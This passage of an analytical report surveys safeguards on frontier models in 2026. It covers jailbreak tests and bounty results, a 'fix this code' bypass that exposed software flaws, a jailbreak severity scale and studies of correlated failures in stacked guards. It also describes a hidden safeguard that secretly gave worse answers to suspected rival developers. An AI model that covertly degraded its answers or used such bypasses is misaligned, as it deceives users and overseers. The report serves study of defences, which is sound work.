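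The barrier must also detect the task in time. In the Chrome test, Fable's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after 27 turns on average. That recall is high, but nobody was trying to evade the classifiers, and an attacker might get something useful before being flagged.

### What testers had found before the launch

Anthropic expected its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and planned to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak became public.

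AISI was still testing Fable on launch day. Within a few hours, its experts had a jailbreak that got the model to give single answers about finding and exploiting flaws. About two days later, they had extended it to tasks with several steps, where it sometimes worked, but they couldn't reliably get the model to complete a long attack. AISI warned against comparing these times with its results for other models, because it had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test.

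Attackers in a public bounty programme made about 100,000 attempts and found no universal jailbreak. Two attacks each worked on a single task, and both tasks were among the simpler ones. These results are weaker evidence than the number of attempts suggests, because participants were attacking Opus 4.8 behind a similar barrier rather than Fable. They also had no API access, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they couldn't rewind a conversation after a block. A private programme that used Fable received only 2,000 submissions, none of them successful.

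Anthropic's own automated attacker had up to 400 turns to get a model to complete a short hacking task, and could rewind the conversation or break the task into smaller pieces. It completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable. The drop from 57% to 5% is the best evidence in the system card that the new barrier was much stronger than the old ones. But Anthropic had also used automated attackers to generate training data for the classifiers, which may have made the test easier for Fable.

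One outside firm, Trajectory Labs, did get a dangerous result when it used Opus 4.8, behind safeguards very similar to Fable's, to exploit a flaw in Firefox. The firm had developed its method against an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. It did not find a universal jailbreak.

### The safeguard that users couldn't see

Fable launched with one more safeguard, aimed at people using it to develop competing frontier models. Unlike the others, it was hidden from users. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original description, which Anthropic has since removed from the system card. When the system detected such work, Fable would still answer, but less effectively. Anthropic could do this by altering the prompt, shifting the model's internal activations or applying a small amount of extra training.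 It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Anthropic's main reason was that Fable might speed up other developers who lacked equally good safeguards. Its terms already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, and it didn't want to help those most willing to break the terms. It later also cited national security, saying it didn't want foreign adversaries to use Claude to optimise their chips (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

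*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement on X in which Anthropic explained why it had made the safeguard secret. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one "can be targeted more narrowly", which let Anthropic release the model quickly with very few false positives.

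Hiding a safeguard does deny attackers feedback, which is also why McKenzie and colleagues advised companies to hide which component had blocked a request. A hidden classifier can also be narrower than a visible one. Users can reword whatever a visible classifier blocks, so it has to flag a wide range of similar requests, many of them harmless. But Anthropic had announced this safeguard in its system card, so a rival lab would have known to compare Fable's answers with another model's.

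Users objected mostly to the secrecy. According to Fortune (2026), they expected a tool either to do what they asked or to tell them it wouldn't. An honest researcher who gets a worse answer because of a visible false positive knows it is worse, but after a hidden one might spend a week looking for a bug in an experiment that failed because of deliberately poor advice. The estimated 0.03% is only 300 exchanges in a million, but anyone working on AI who got a bad answer had to wonder whether it was one of the 300. Nobody outside the company could easily check the estimate.

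Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* took the objection further. Even a careful published account of how a developer trained a model to behave gives users little assurance if another part of the system can change that behaviour while the model is running. Forethought wants companies to give guarantees about that stage too.

Other critics disliked the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, proposed that the lab with the best model agree not to use it for frontier AI development, while everyone else should have access to it. Willison thought it would have been much better to drop this category of refusals entirely.

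The day after the launch, Anthropic agreed to stop hiding the restriction but kept it in place. It said it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Flagged requests would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, and developers using the API would receive a reason for each refusal.

The reversal was right. Anthropic had made its safeguards against hacking and biological weapons visible from the start, even though probing could do the most harm in those areas, so it is hard to see why a restriction on building competing models had to be secret.

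### Export controls and a worldwide suspension

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to Fortune (2026), the government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

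The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) describes the bypass, based on an account by Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic had asked to review the report. The researchers gave Fable code with known flaws. It refused to review the code for security problems, but when they asked it to fix the code, it wrote patches. A model has to find a flaw to patch it, so an attacker could use the same request to learn where the flaws are. The researchers then turned the output into test scripts by hand. According to Anthropic, in one case Fable also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

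The two sides disagree about what happened before the order. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that the government told Anthropic about the jailbreak and that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, played it down. He also claimed, according to Tom's Hardware, that the company refused to fix it. A senior White House official told Politico, as quoted by IAPP, that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

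According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the national security concern, and the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and argued that applying the same standard to every company would stop essentially all releases of frontier models.

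The bypass may not have been the only reason for the order. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a separate worry about access to Mythos from China. A better classifier around Fable wouldn't help with that, because Mythos was the version with fewer safeguards. Senator Mark Warner, quoted by CyberScoop, questioned whether the government was acting on objective security concerns, given its hostility to Anthropic. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the company's earlier disputes with the administration.

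### Was the bypass serious?

Anthropic mainly argues that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. It tested weaker models, and several of them, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the single exploit demonstration.

Many outside experts took Anthropic's side. Moussouris agreed that the bypass was easy, but said that fixing bugs is the most valuable thing an AI model can do for defenders. Former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, which about 100 security professionals signed. According to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), they argued that the problem Amazon found also exists in other leading models. The letter reflects the views of many professionals, but they didn't have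 to test the bypass before signing.

The comparison with weaker models covers only the flaws in Amazon's report, and Anthropic described the ones it had seen as simple and already known. The comparison is therefore little guide to what Fable might find in harder code once a request gets past the classifier. In the system card's tests, the underlying model found crashing flaws in 80.0% of programs and Opus in 61.5%, so the same request might sometimes have turned up flaws that Opus would miss.

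Even so, the model's lead in finding flaws is much smaller than its lead in writing exploits, and the one exploit demonstration in the report was within Haiku's abilities. On this evidence, the bypass was worth fixing but a poor reason to withdraw a product worldwide. Anthropic says officials didn't share any stronger evidence with it.

Anthropic's defence was also a little too sweeping. It said that nobody had reported a concerning narrow jailbreak of Fable that led to a harmful result. This holds only because Trajectory Labs was testing Opus, rather than Fable, when it exploited a Firefox flaw through nearly the same safeguards. That exploit is probably more dangerous than anything in Amazon's report.

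### What the patch bought

The government let some US organisations return to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable came back on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Anthropic also says that government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tried the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

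Users had already been complaining about the old classifier, and the new one flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. Anthropic didn't say how many more. If the increase were half a percentage point, a million ordinary coding requests would produce 5,000 extra fallbacks, nearly all for honest developers.

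Moussouris had written that the bypass "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without weakening the model for defence. She was wrong if she meant that no classifier could block it. But she was right that blocking it would make the model less useful to defenders, because most requests like the one in Amazon's report are normal requests from programmers.

Like any score against a known attack, the 99% figure doesn't cover someone who asks for the same information another way.

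A blocked request now goes to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had just shown could find the same flaws. Unless Opus's own safeguards stop the request, the user may get much the same answer as before the patch. The patch adds security only if the technique could have led Fable to flaws that Opus can't find, and Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability.

After the relaunch, Anthropic published a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers should and shouldn't block. "Dual use" here means useful to both attackers and defenders.

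| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't | Block until Anthropic can better control who has access |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
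| Benign | Debugging, fixing simple or already identified flaws | Allow |

Amazon's technique spans the last two rows because it involved requesting a benign task, and the answer also contained low-risk information. A classifier that blocks this technique more than 99% of the time is bound to block some of the work that Anthropic says it wants to allow.

Anthropic later loosened the cybersecurity safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported on 1 September that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

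### Grading jailbreaks by severity

The companies and the government had no agreed way to rate how severe a jailbreak was. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published an early version after the relaunch. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale rates jailbreaks for hacking from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

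Assessors score a jailbreak on four points:

1. how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools already available;
2. how many different targets or tasks it works on;
3. how little effort and skill it takes to turn it into a working attack;
4. how easily an attacker could find or obtain it.

Assessors add up the scores to get a provisional level. They can then raise the level if it seems to underestimate the danger, for example because no quick fix exists, but they can't lower it. If the first score is zero, the assessment stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0.

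Anthropic illustrates the first score with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell before anyone else knew about it would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would score zero, because every scanner can detect the flaw and the attacker would gain nothing.

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's bypass would also score zero on this point, because weaker models could do everything in the report. It would therefore be rated CJS-0, even though it was very easy to use. That result is defensible, but it depends entirely on what the assessors compare the jailbreak with. An official who asked what Fable might find in other code could reasonably give it a 1 or a 2, and its ease of use would then raise the total. The draft doesn't settle which comparison to use, so it might not have ended the argument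 in June.

Rating jailbreaks by comparison with available tools has another drawback. If one company releases a capable model with a weak barrier, jailbreaks of every other company's model are rated less severe. This makes sense for a single jailbreak, because the attacker could use the less protected model anyway. But if every company reasons this way, none has much reason to fix its barrier first.

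Adding the scores can also hide large differences. A jailbreak that gives expert attackers severe new abilities, but works on only one target and is secret and hard to use, might score 4, 0, 0 and 0. A jailbreak that scores 1 on all four would have the same total. Assessors can raise the level in the first case, so their judgement matters more than the formula. The draft would be more useful if it specified who the assessors are.

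Anthropic also opened a channel for reporting hacking jailbreaks of Fable. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* praises the channel for letting anyone submit a finding without signing a confidentiality agreement and share it with other affected companies. It criticises Anthropic for not paying for these reports and for leaving out chemical, biological and other kinds of jailbreak. It also says that most labs exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes altogether.

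### The biology classifier in August

On 7 August, Anthropic replaced the broad biology classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the new one cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing.

Anthropic had blocked almost all biology at launch because building something more precise would have delayed Fable by weeks or months. It then rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe the harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier. People could now ask Fable about their lab results or symptoms or get help with a biology course, and doctors and nurses could use it for more of their clinical work.

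Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered a fallback, which by then was to the newer Claude Opus 5. Anthropic conceded that Fable wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. In these fields, the harmless and harmful versions of a task can be almost identical. For example, making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on the toxic parts of snake venom.

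Fallbacks fell by 85%, so about 15 remained for every 100 at launch. That figure doesn't measure how many of those 15 were mistakes, or whether the new classifier misses more dangerous requests than the old one. Anthropic says only that it checked the classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research.

Still, the improvement is probably real. The original classifier blocked nearly the whole subject, so most of the questions it flagged must have had no connection to weapons. A classifier can learn to allow a question about cholesterol without getting worse at recognising one about making a virus more infectious. Further reductions will be harder because they have to come from ambiguous requests.

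*Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 answers biology questions without a fallback of its own, because Anthropic considers it less dangerous in that area. A virologist who triggers Fable's classifier still gets an answer from Opus 5. If a future Opus model becomes as good at biology as Fable is now, falling back to it will no longer remove the dangerous ability, and Anthropic will have to use an older model or block the request.

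### Verified access for professionals

No classifier can determine from the text alone whether the person asking for an exploit has permission to test the system. Anthropic makes the same point about high-risk security work, where the identity and authorisation of the person doing it matter most. It therefore checks customers before lifting some of the safeguards for them.

By August, Anthropic had several such arrangements. The Glasswing partners used Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards. Security professionals outside that group could apply to the Cyber Verification Program for dual-use work with Opus 4.8, a much weaker model. At launch, Anthropic had planned to offer biologists Fable without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones. It later introduced the Life Sciences Verification Program, which offers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive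 biology safeguards.

Removing only the safeguards that get in the way of someone's work is sensible. A vaccine researcher doesn't need help writing exploits, and if an attacker steals the researcher's account, the cybersecurity classifiers are still running.

But few people can get this access. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 · Claude Mythos 5.1* describes the biology programme as invite-only. A large drug company can presumably prove what it does, while a graduate student, an independent security researcher or a small lab in a poor country may find that much harder. Until Anthropic can vet many more people, these researchers get the fallback model for the same work.

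## August 2026: Whether stacked safeguards fail independently

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra both combine refusal training with classifiers, and a deployer can add guard models on top. The usual argument for stacking safeguards is that their failure probabilities multiply. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion.

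This works only if the safeguards fail independently, meaning that one safeguard's failure doesn't make another's more likely. If all ten techniques always fail in the same circumstances, the chance of failure stays at 10%, the same as with one technique.

The US nuclear regulator's definition of layered defence, which *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) quotes, asks for layers that are "independent and redundant". The same paper describes an aircraft accident involving a bomb with four safety mechanisms. The bomb's fall disengaged one and the break-up of the aircraft disabled two more, so only the fourth still worked. For AI, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggests "multiple independent and overlapping layers of defence", and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats layered defence as a core principle. Finding out whether two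 particular layers are independent is much harder than recommending that they should be.

### Two layers on the same input

Suppose that two layers check the same input and either can block it. An attack gets through only if both miss it. If the layers' miss rates are p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the chance of this is

joint failure = p₁·p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂))

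Suppose two layers have miss rates of 0.2 and 0.1. If their failures are independent, both layers miss 0.02 of attacks, and the weaker layer stops four fifths of the attacks that the stronger one misses. A correlation of 0.5 adds 0.5 × √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.06, raising the joint miss rate to 0.08. The weaker layer then stops only one fifth of the attacks that the stronger one misses.

A correlation of 0.5 is also worse than it sounds, because it removes three quarters of the benefit that independence would have given. The correlation between these two layers can't exceed about 0.67, since the share of attacks that both miss can't be larger than the 10% that the stronger one misses.

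Correlated errors reduce the number of harmless requests that are blocked. If two layers each wrongly block 1% of harmless requests, together they block about 2% when their errors are independent, but only 1% when they make the same mistakes. The layer that adds the most security may therefore also add the most wrongly blocked requests.

The formula doesn't apply to a strict cascade, which blocks an exchange only if both classifiers flag it. An attacker has to get past only one of them, so the second stage isn't an additional safeguard. With the same miss rates, independent classifiers would let through 28% of attacks, and a correlation of 0.5 would reduce this to 22%.

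### Why separate safeguards fail together

Software engineers once hoped to make critical programs reliable by having several teams write the same program separately. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) recounts that when Knight and Leveson tested this with 27 programs, the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee's explanation was that some inputs are hard for everyone.

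The same reasoning applies to guards. Suppose half of all attacks are crude and never get past either of two guards, while the other half are clever and get past each guard 40% of the time. Each guard misses 20% of attacks overall, so multiplying the rates predicts that both will miss 4%. But both miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the clever attacks, which is 8% of all attacks, or twice the prediction. This happens even though the guards' errors on any particular attack are unrelated, and it could happen even if the guards had different designs and no training data in common.

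Shared training can make this worse. Ghanem argues that an AI model testing software it built is likely to overlook the kinds of flaw it tends to produce. A guard with the same base model as the protected model might likewise fail to recognise a disguise that works on the protected model, but this hypothesis needs testing.

### Seven safeguards around a small model

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (August 2026), Alotaibi and Ahmed directly tested whether stacked safeguards fail independently. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open chat model from 2023 that refuses relatively few requests, and tried to get answers to 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark. They set the thresholds of the filters and probes so that each blocked about 1% of ordinary instructions from an outside dataset.

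The main attack was an automated search for prompts that worked. The search had information about which safeguard it faced, and the researchers ran it three times against each one. They then repeated the test with a language model that read the protected model's replies and rewrote its own prompts. The table's last column shows how many of 100 harmless requests each arrangement refused. The benchmark's makers wrote these requests as counterparts to the harmful ones.

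| Safeguard | How it works | Success of automated search | Success of rewriting model | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks improbable text, like the perplexity filters of 2023 | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Token-anomaly check | Blocks unusual tokens without using a model | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Early-layer probe | Reads an early layer of the protected model | 75% | 21% | 15% |
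| Middle-layer probe | Reads a middle layer | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Refusal prompt | Adds a system prompt that encourages refusal | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Majority vote | Has the model answer several altered copies of the prompt | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Guard model | Classifies requests and answers | 3% | 19% | 26% |

Against the automated search, the guard model cut attack success from 74% to 3%, the majority vote helped a little, and the other five safeguards made no measurable difference.

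The rewriting model got 19% of its attacks past the same guard with a median of 24 prompts per request, compared with 720 for the search, so more attempts can't explain why it did better. Alotaibi and Ahmed think the guard recognised the search's prompts as jailbreak attempts, while the rewriting model changed the requests themselves until they looked harmless.

The guard hardly reduced the rewriting model's success rate, which was only 22% with no safeguard. The refusal prompt cut that rate to 7%, although it had been useless against the search. A deployer who had tested only one of these attacks would have kept only the safeguard that worked against it. Keeping both might be worthwhile, although the refusal prompt alone made the model refuse 39% of the harmless requests.

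Grading errors can't explain differences this large. One of the researchers checked 618 answers by hand and judged more of them harmful than the automatic grader had. Using the researcher's judgments where available raised the search's success rates by up to six percentage points.

### Three questions that sound alike

Someone who asks whether two safeguards fail together might mean any of three things:

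1. Can an attacker get the same harmful requests past each safeguard, using a different prompt for each?
2. Does the same prompt get past both?
3. How often does an attack on the whole stack succeed?

These questions can have different answers. An attacker might find one prompt that gets a request past a likelihood filter and another that gets the same request past a guard model, while each safeguard would block the prompt that got past the other. The answer would then be yes to the first question and no to the second. Only the second concerns the quantity in the formula. The third matters most to a deployer. The first two don't settle it, because an attacker can design a prompt for the whole stack and the safeguards can interfere with each other.

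#### The same requests

For the first question, Alotaibi and Ahmed compared which of the 100 requests the automated search got past each safeguard. Among the 15 pairs of safeguards that didn't include the guard model, the correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, which looks like a serious shared weakness.

But they had also run the search three times against Vicuna with no safeguards, and the average correlation between pairs of runs was 0.62. Some requests are easier to get answered than others, so two attacks tend to succeed on the same requests regardless of which safeguards, if any, are in place.

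No pair's failure correlation was distinguishable from that level. The highest was only 0.026 above it, while correlations between undefended runs ranged from 0.56 to 0.66. When the researchers controlled for how often each request succeeded without safeguards, the average correlation among these pairs fell from 0.59 to 0.17.

Pairs that included the guard model had correlations of only 0.01 to 0.11. However, the guard blocked almost everything, which left very few failures to compare, so the low correlations don't show that it complements the other safeguards especially well.

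The safeguards' failures were strongly correlated, but the test couldn't show that any particular combination of safeguards was responsible. A deployer choosing which safeguards to combine therefore can't tell from the correlations which pairs to avoid. This doesn't make the stack any safer, since correlated failures let through just as many attacks whether the correlation comes from easy requests or from similar designs.

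#### The same prompts

To answer the second question, the researchers pooled 800 prompts from the searches against the seven safeguards and the undefended model, then tried every prompt on every safeguard. The guard model blocked 786, the middle-layer probe 30, and the token-anomaly check 7. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe blocked none, so both gave the same results as having no safeguard. Their correlation of exactly 1 is therefore not evidence of a shared blind spot.

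A correlation between two safeguards is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also runs the same prompts with no safeguard. These figures come from one run of each search, so they are less certain than the results for the first question.

The middle-layer probe separated the benchmark's harmful requests from the harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.93 and blocked 89 of the 100 harmful requests when they were asked plainly. But it blocked none of the 300 prompts from the searches against it. Its threshold, set to block about 1% of ordinary instructions, also transferred badly to the benchmark, where it blocked 26% of the harmless requests.

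This is evidence against Anthropic's argument in January that a model's internal representations are hard to manipulate. The search had an unusual advantage, since it could check each candidate prompt against the probe. But only 100 of the 800 pooled prompts came from the search against that probe, and the probe missed nearly all of the other 700 too, so an attacker apparently didn't need to know it was there.

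The result may not carry over to Anthropic's probe, which reads every layer of a far stronger model and missed only about 1.4% of recorded human attacks. The early-layer probe was better at distinguishing two collections of harmless text (AUROC 0.87) than at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones (0.64), so it had probably learned to recognise topics or styles more than harm.

#### The whole stack

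The search succeeded in 2.3% of attempts against all seven safeguards together, compared with 3.0% against the guard model alone. The difference is well within random variation, so the six additional safeguards added no detectable security.

The error in the usual arithmetic is clearer for the stack without the guard. Multiplying the six remaining success rates in the table predicts that about 14% of attacks will get through, but 57% did when Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the six together. The strongest of the six let through 65% on its own, so adding the other five helped, but far less than predicted.

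The researchers also made a more careful prediction by counting only the requests that had got past all six safeguards in separate tests. This method allows for some requests getting through more easily than others, but its prediction of 47% was still too optimistic. They also tested four pairs of safeguards, and no pair did better than its stronger safeguard alone.

The full stack refused 83 of the 100 harmless requests. When the safeguards were tested alone, at least one refused each of 60 of these requests, but none refused the other 23. The refusal prompt and the majority vote change the prompt or how the model answers, so together they can cause refusals that neither causes alone. The stack also refused 398 of 400 prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless questions that models tend to refuse. Vicuna alone refused 16% of them.

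Both sets are borderline by design, so ordinary users' questions would trigger fewer refusals. But the full stack still compares poorly with the guard model alone. The guard let through 3% of the search's attacks and refused 26% of the harmless counterparts, while the full stack let through about as many attacks and refused 83% of the harmless counterparts.

### How far these results reach

Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the work on Llama-2-7b-chat, another seven-billion-parameter model from 2023. It refuses much more readily, and the search succeeded only about 15% of the time with no safeguards. The correlations between undefended runs ranged from 0.17 to 0.50, which is too wide to serve as a baseline. After two runs, it had seemed clear that no pair of safeguards was correlated above the undefended level. With the third run included, the data no longer supported that conclusion, which is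 a good reason to distrust any such comparison based on two runs.

The full stack around Llama 2 stopped all 300 attacks, but it also refused every harmless request in both test sets. Llama 2 had already refused half of the matched requests without any safeguards. The stack of six safeguards without the guard let through 6.3% of attacks, which was no better than its strongest member alone, which let through 5.3%.

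Both protected models are old and small, and several of the safeguards are weak by 2026 standards. The attacks used single prompts, not long conversations. The exact figures are therefore poor evidence about the barriers around Claude or ChatGPT. The broader finding is that measuring safeguards separately can greatly overstate their combined protection. This is more likely to hold because it doesn't depend on the particular models. It also fits the work of McKenzie and colleagues, who had broken a barrier by attacking its components in turn.

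The same method would be hard to use on a leading company's barrier, because measuring a correlation requires a reasonable number of failures. Anthropic's testers found only one high-risk vulnerability in its January design, which is too few to estimate how often the probe and the text classifier fail together under a serious attack. Companies with stronger barriers may therefore have to go longer without testing their assumption that the layers fail independently.

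A further difficulty is that attackers look for exactly the prompts that all the layers miss, whereas calculations about redundant machines usually assume that conditions don't adapt to the machines' weaknesses. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore want anyone who reports a correlation to name the attack that produced it.

### Is a guard from another family safer?

A deployer using one of Meta's Llama models could protect it with Llama Guard, which comes from the same family, or with a guard model from Google or Alibaba. Using another company's guard seems safer, because a way of disguising harmful requests that works on one company's model might not work on another's.

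Models from different companies share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models, most of them on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a larger leaderboard, sharing a company raised agreement by about 7 percentage points and sharing an architecture by about 8. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies.

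This suggests that choosing a guard from another company helps a little, and may help less as models improve. But a deployer needs to know how often two guards are both wrong on the same exchange. How often models agree when both are wrong doesn't quite measure this, because a guard usually chooses between "harmful" and "harmless", so two guards that are both wrong always agree. A small exploratory test in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) comes closer. Four GPT and Claude models all failed the same 6 of 46 difficult science questions. They tended to be confident in their shared wrong answers, so a second opinion from another company's model would not necessarily have raised doubt.

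Ghanem suggests why using a different vendor is only a partial solution. Two companies may use different training methods but still train their models on much of the same public text and give them similar tools and instructions.

There is little direct evidence on guards. *Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that three guards each lowered attack success on Llama-3-8B by a similar amount. The rate fell from 77.5% to 63.0% with Llama Guard 3 (from the same family as the protected model), 62.0% with Google's ShieldGemma and 59.0% with Alibaba's Qwen3Guard.

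An outside guard might have a clear advantage only because it is a better guard. *TRACE* (2026) found that guards built on Alibaba's Qwen models generally detected more unsafe content than guards of similar size built on Llama, Mistral or Gemma. Larger guards within a family also did better. A deployer who replaced Llama Guard with a Qwen-based guard might therefore see fewer attacks succeed even if the safeguards' failures were no more independent than before. For most deployers, a guard's performance on their own traffic is probably a better reason to choose it than which company made it.

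#### What agents add

In another study from August 2026, *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj varied how similar two models were. They gave pairs of AI agents 18,000 missions and scored the results with fixed rules instead of an AI judge. They then measured how often both agents failed among the missions where at least one did.

| Pair of agents | Both failed, as a share of missions where either failed |
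|---|---|
| Two copies of one model | 90% |
| Different models from one company | 74% |
| Models from different companies | 79% |

If the failures had been independent, the share would have been about a quarter in every row. Changing the model helped, but the agents still failed together most of the time.

Changing the company as well as the model had no reliable benefit on measures that account for different failure rates. The 74% in the table, which seems to favor staying with one company, is lower mainly because the second model in that pair was weaker and often failed alone.

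These agents' results are only indirect evidence about guards. The agents had to complete missions, which can fail in more ways than choosing a label can, and nobody was trying to deceive them. In the main test, one agent passed its work to the other, so a mistake by the first could cause the second to fail. Bhardwaj and colleagues found the same benefit from changing the model in smaller tests where the agents worked separately, so the handoff can't explain the whole pattern. Some missions may have been hard for any model, just as some harmful requests are easy to get past any safeguard.

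### A different kind of safeguard

Combining safeguards that use different methods looks more promising than combining safeguards from different companies. In January, Anthropic's probe and text classifier made less similar mistakes than two text classifiers did. In October 2026, *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) reported a larger difference between the mistakes of AI judges and those of a set of fixed rules.

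The study examined checks on actions an AI agent is about to take, such as deleting a database. Four AI judges and 174 text-matching rules each assessed 1,119 proposed actions, of which 560 should have been blocked. The table compares two pairs. Both judges in the first pair are Claude models, and one of them is also in the second.

| Pair | Missed by each alone | Missed by both if independent | Actually missed by both |
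|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

In the formula, the first pair's result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43. The rules missed more than the second judge did, but they complemented the first judge much better because they caught most of what it missed. Among the judges whose model versions were on record, Yang found no advantage from combining judges from different companies.

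The 1.3% is only seven actions, and Yang's formal tests could not establish that the rules and the judges failed independently. Still, the gap between 1.3% and 5.2% is large enough to matter when choosing a second layer.

Making a layer more accurate doesn't necessarily make it more useful in a stack. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the rule set's own miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, on a stricter count that also treated referrals to a human as misses, but the new rules caught nothing that a group of three judges had let through. To improve a stack, a deployer should therefore look for a layer that stops some of the attacks that currently get past every existing layer.

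Rules work only where someone has written suitable ones. Yang's original rules missed 53% of the actions they should have blocked in a separate set that mostly involved cloud systems and software supply chains. The study also didn't test attackers who adapted to the rules. An attacker who knew the rules could word a harmful action so that none of them matched, leaving the judge as the only layer.

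## August to November 2026: Gaps in coverage and review after the answer

Calculations about stacked layers assume that every layer is running. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed that the company's classifiers against biological weapons had not run for eleven months on traffic from its human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk to its models and rate their answers.

### The setting that switched the classifiers off

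*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes a gap in coverage that lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with a model instead of only rating a fixed set of answers.

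Outside vendors had vetted these people, and Anthropic admits that many vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers it plans for. It adds in a footnote that a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, and that a job as a red-teamer would have been enough.

The cause was a single setting, meant only for internal use, that stopped the classifiers from blocking anything. Such a setting is useful because a company's own testers need to see what a model does without the barrier, but this one also switched off logging. Flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms", so the only way to find it later was to go back to the raw transcripts.

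If blocking alone had been off, reviewers could have started seeing flags within days. Even without logs, the lack of flags was a clue. Anthropic's later search found more than 1,100 high-risk transcripts from its own teams and from red-teaming exercises, or about a hundred a month, and none had led to a recorded flag. A classifier that produces no flags from a hundred dangerous conversations a month is almost certainly not working. A company can check for this by sending a known harmful prompt through every route each day and confirming that a flag arrives.

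Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message that a person had sent in those eleven months for harmful biological content. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams, who use the same infrastructure, had produced 757 of them. Of the other 440, all but 62 came from deliberate red-teaming.

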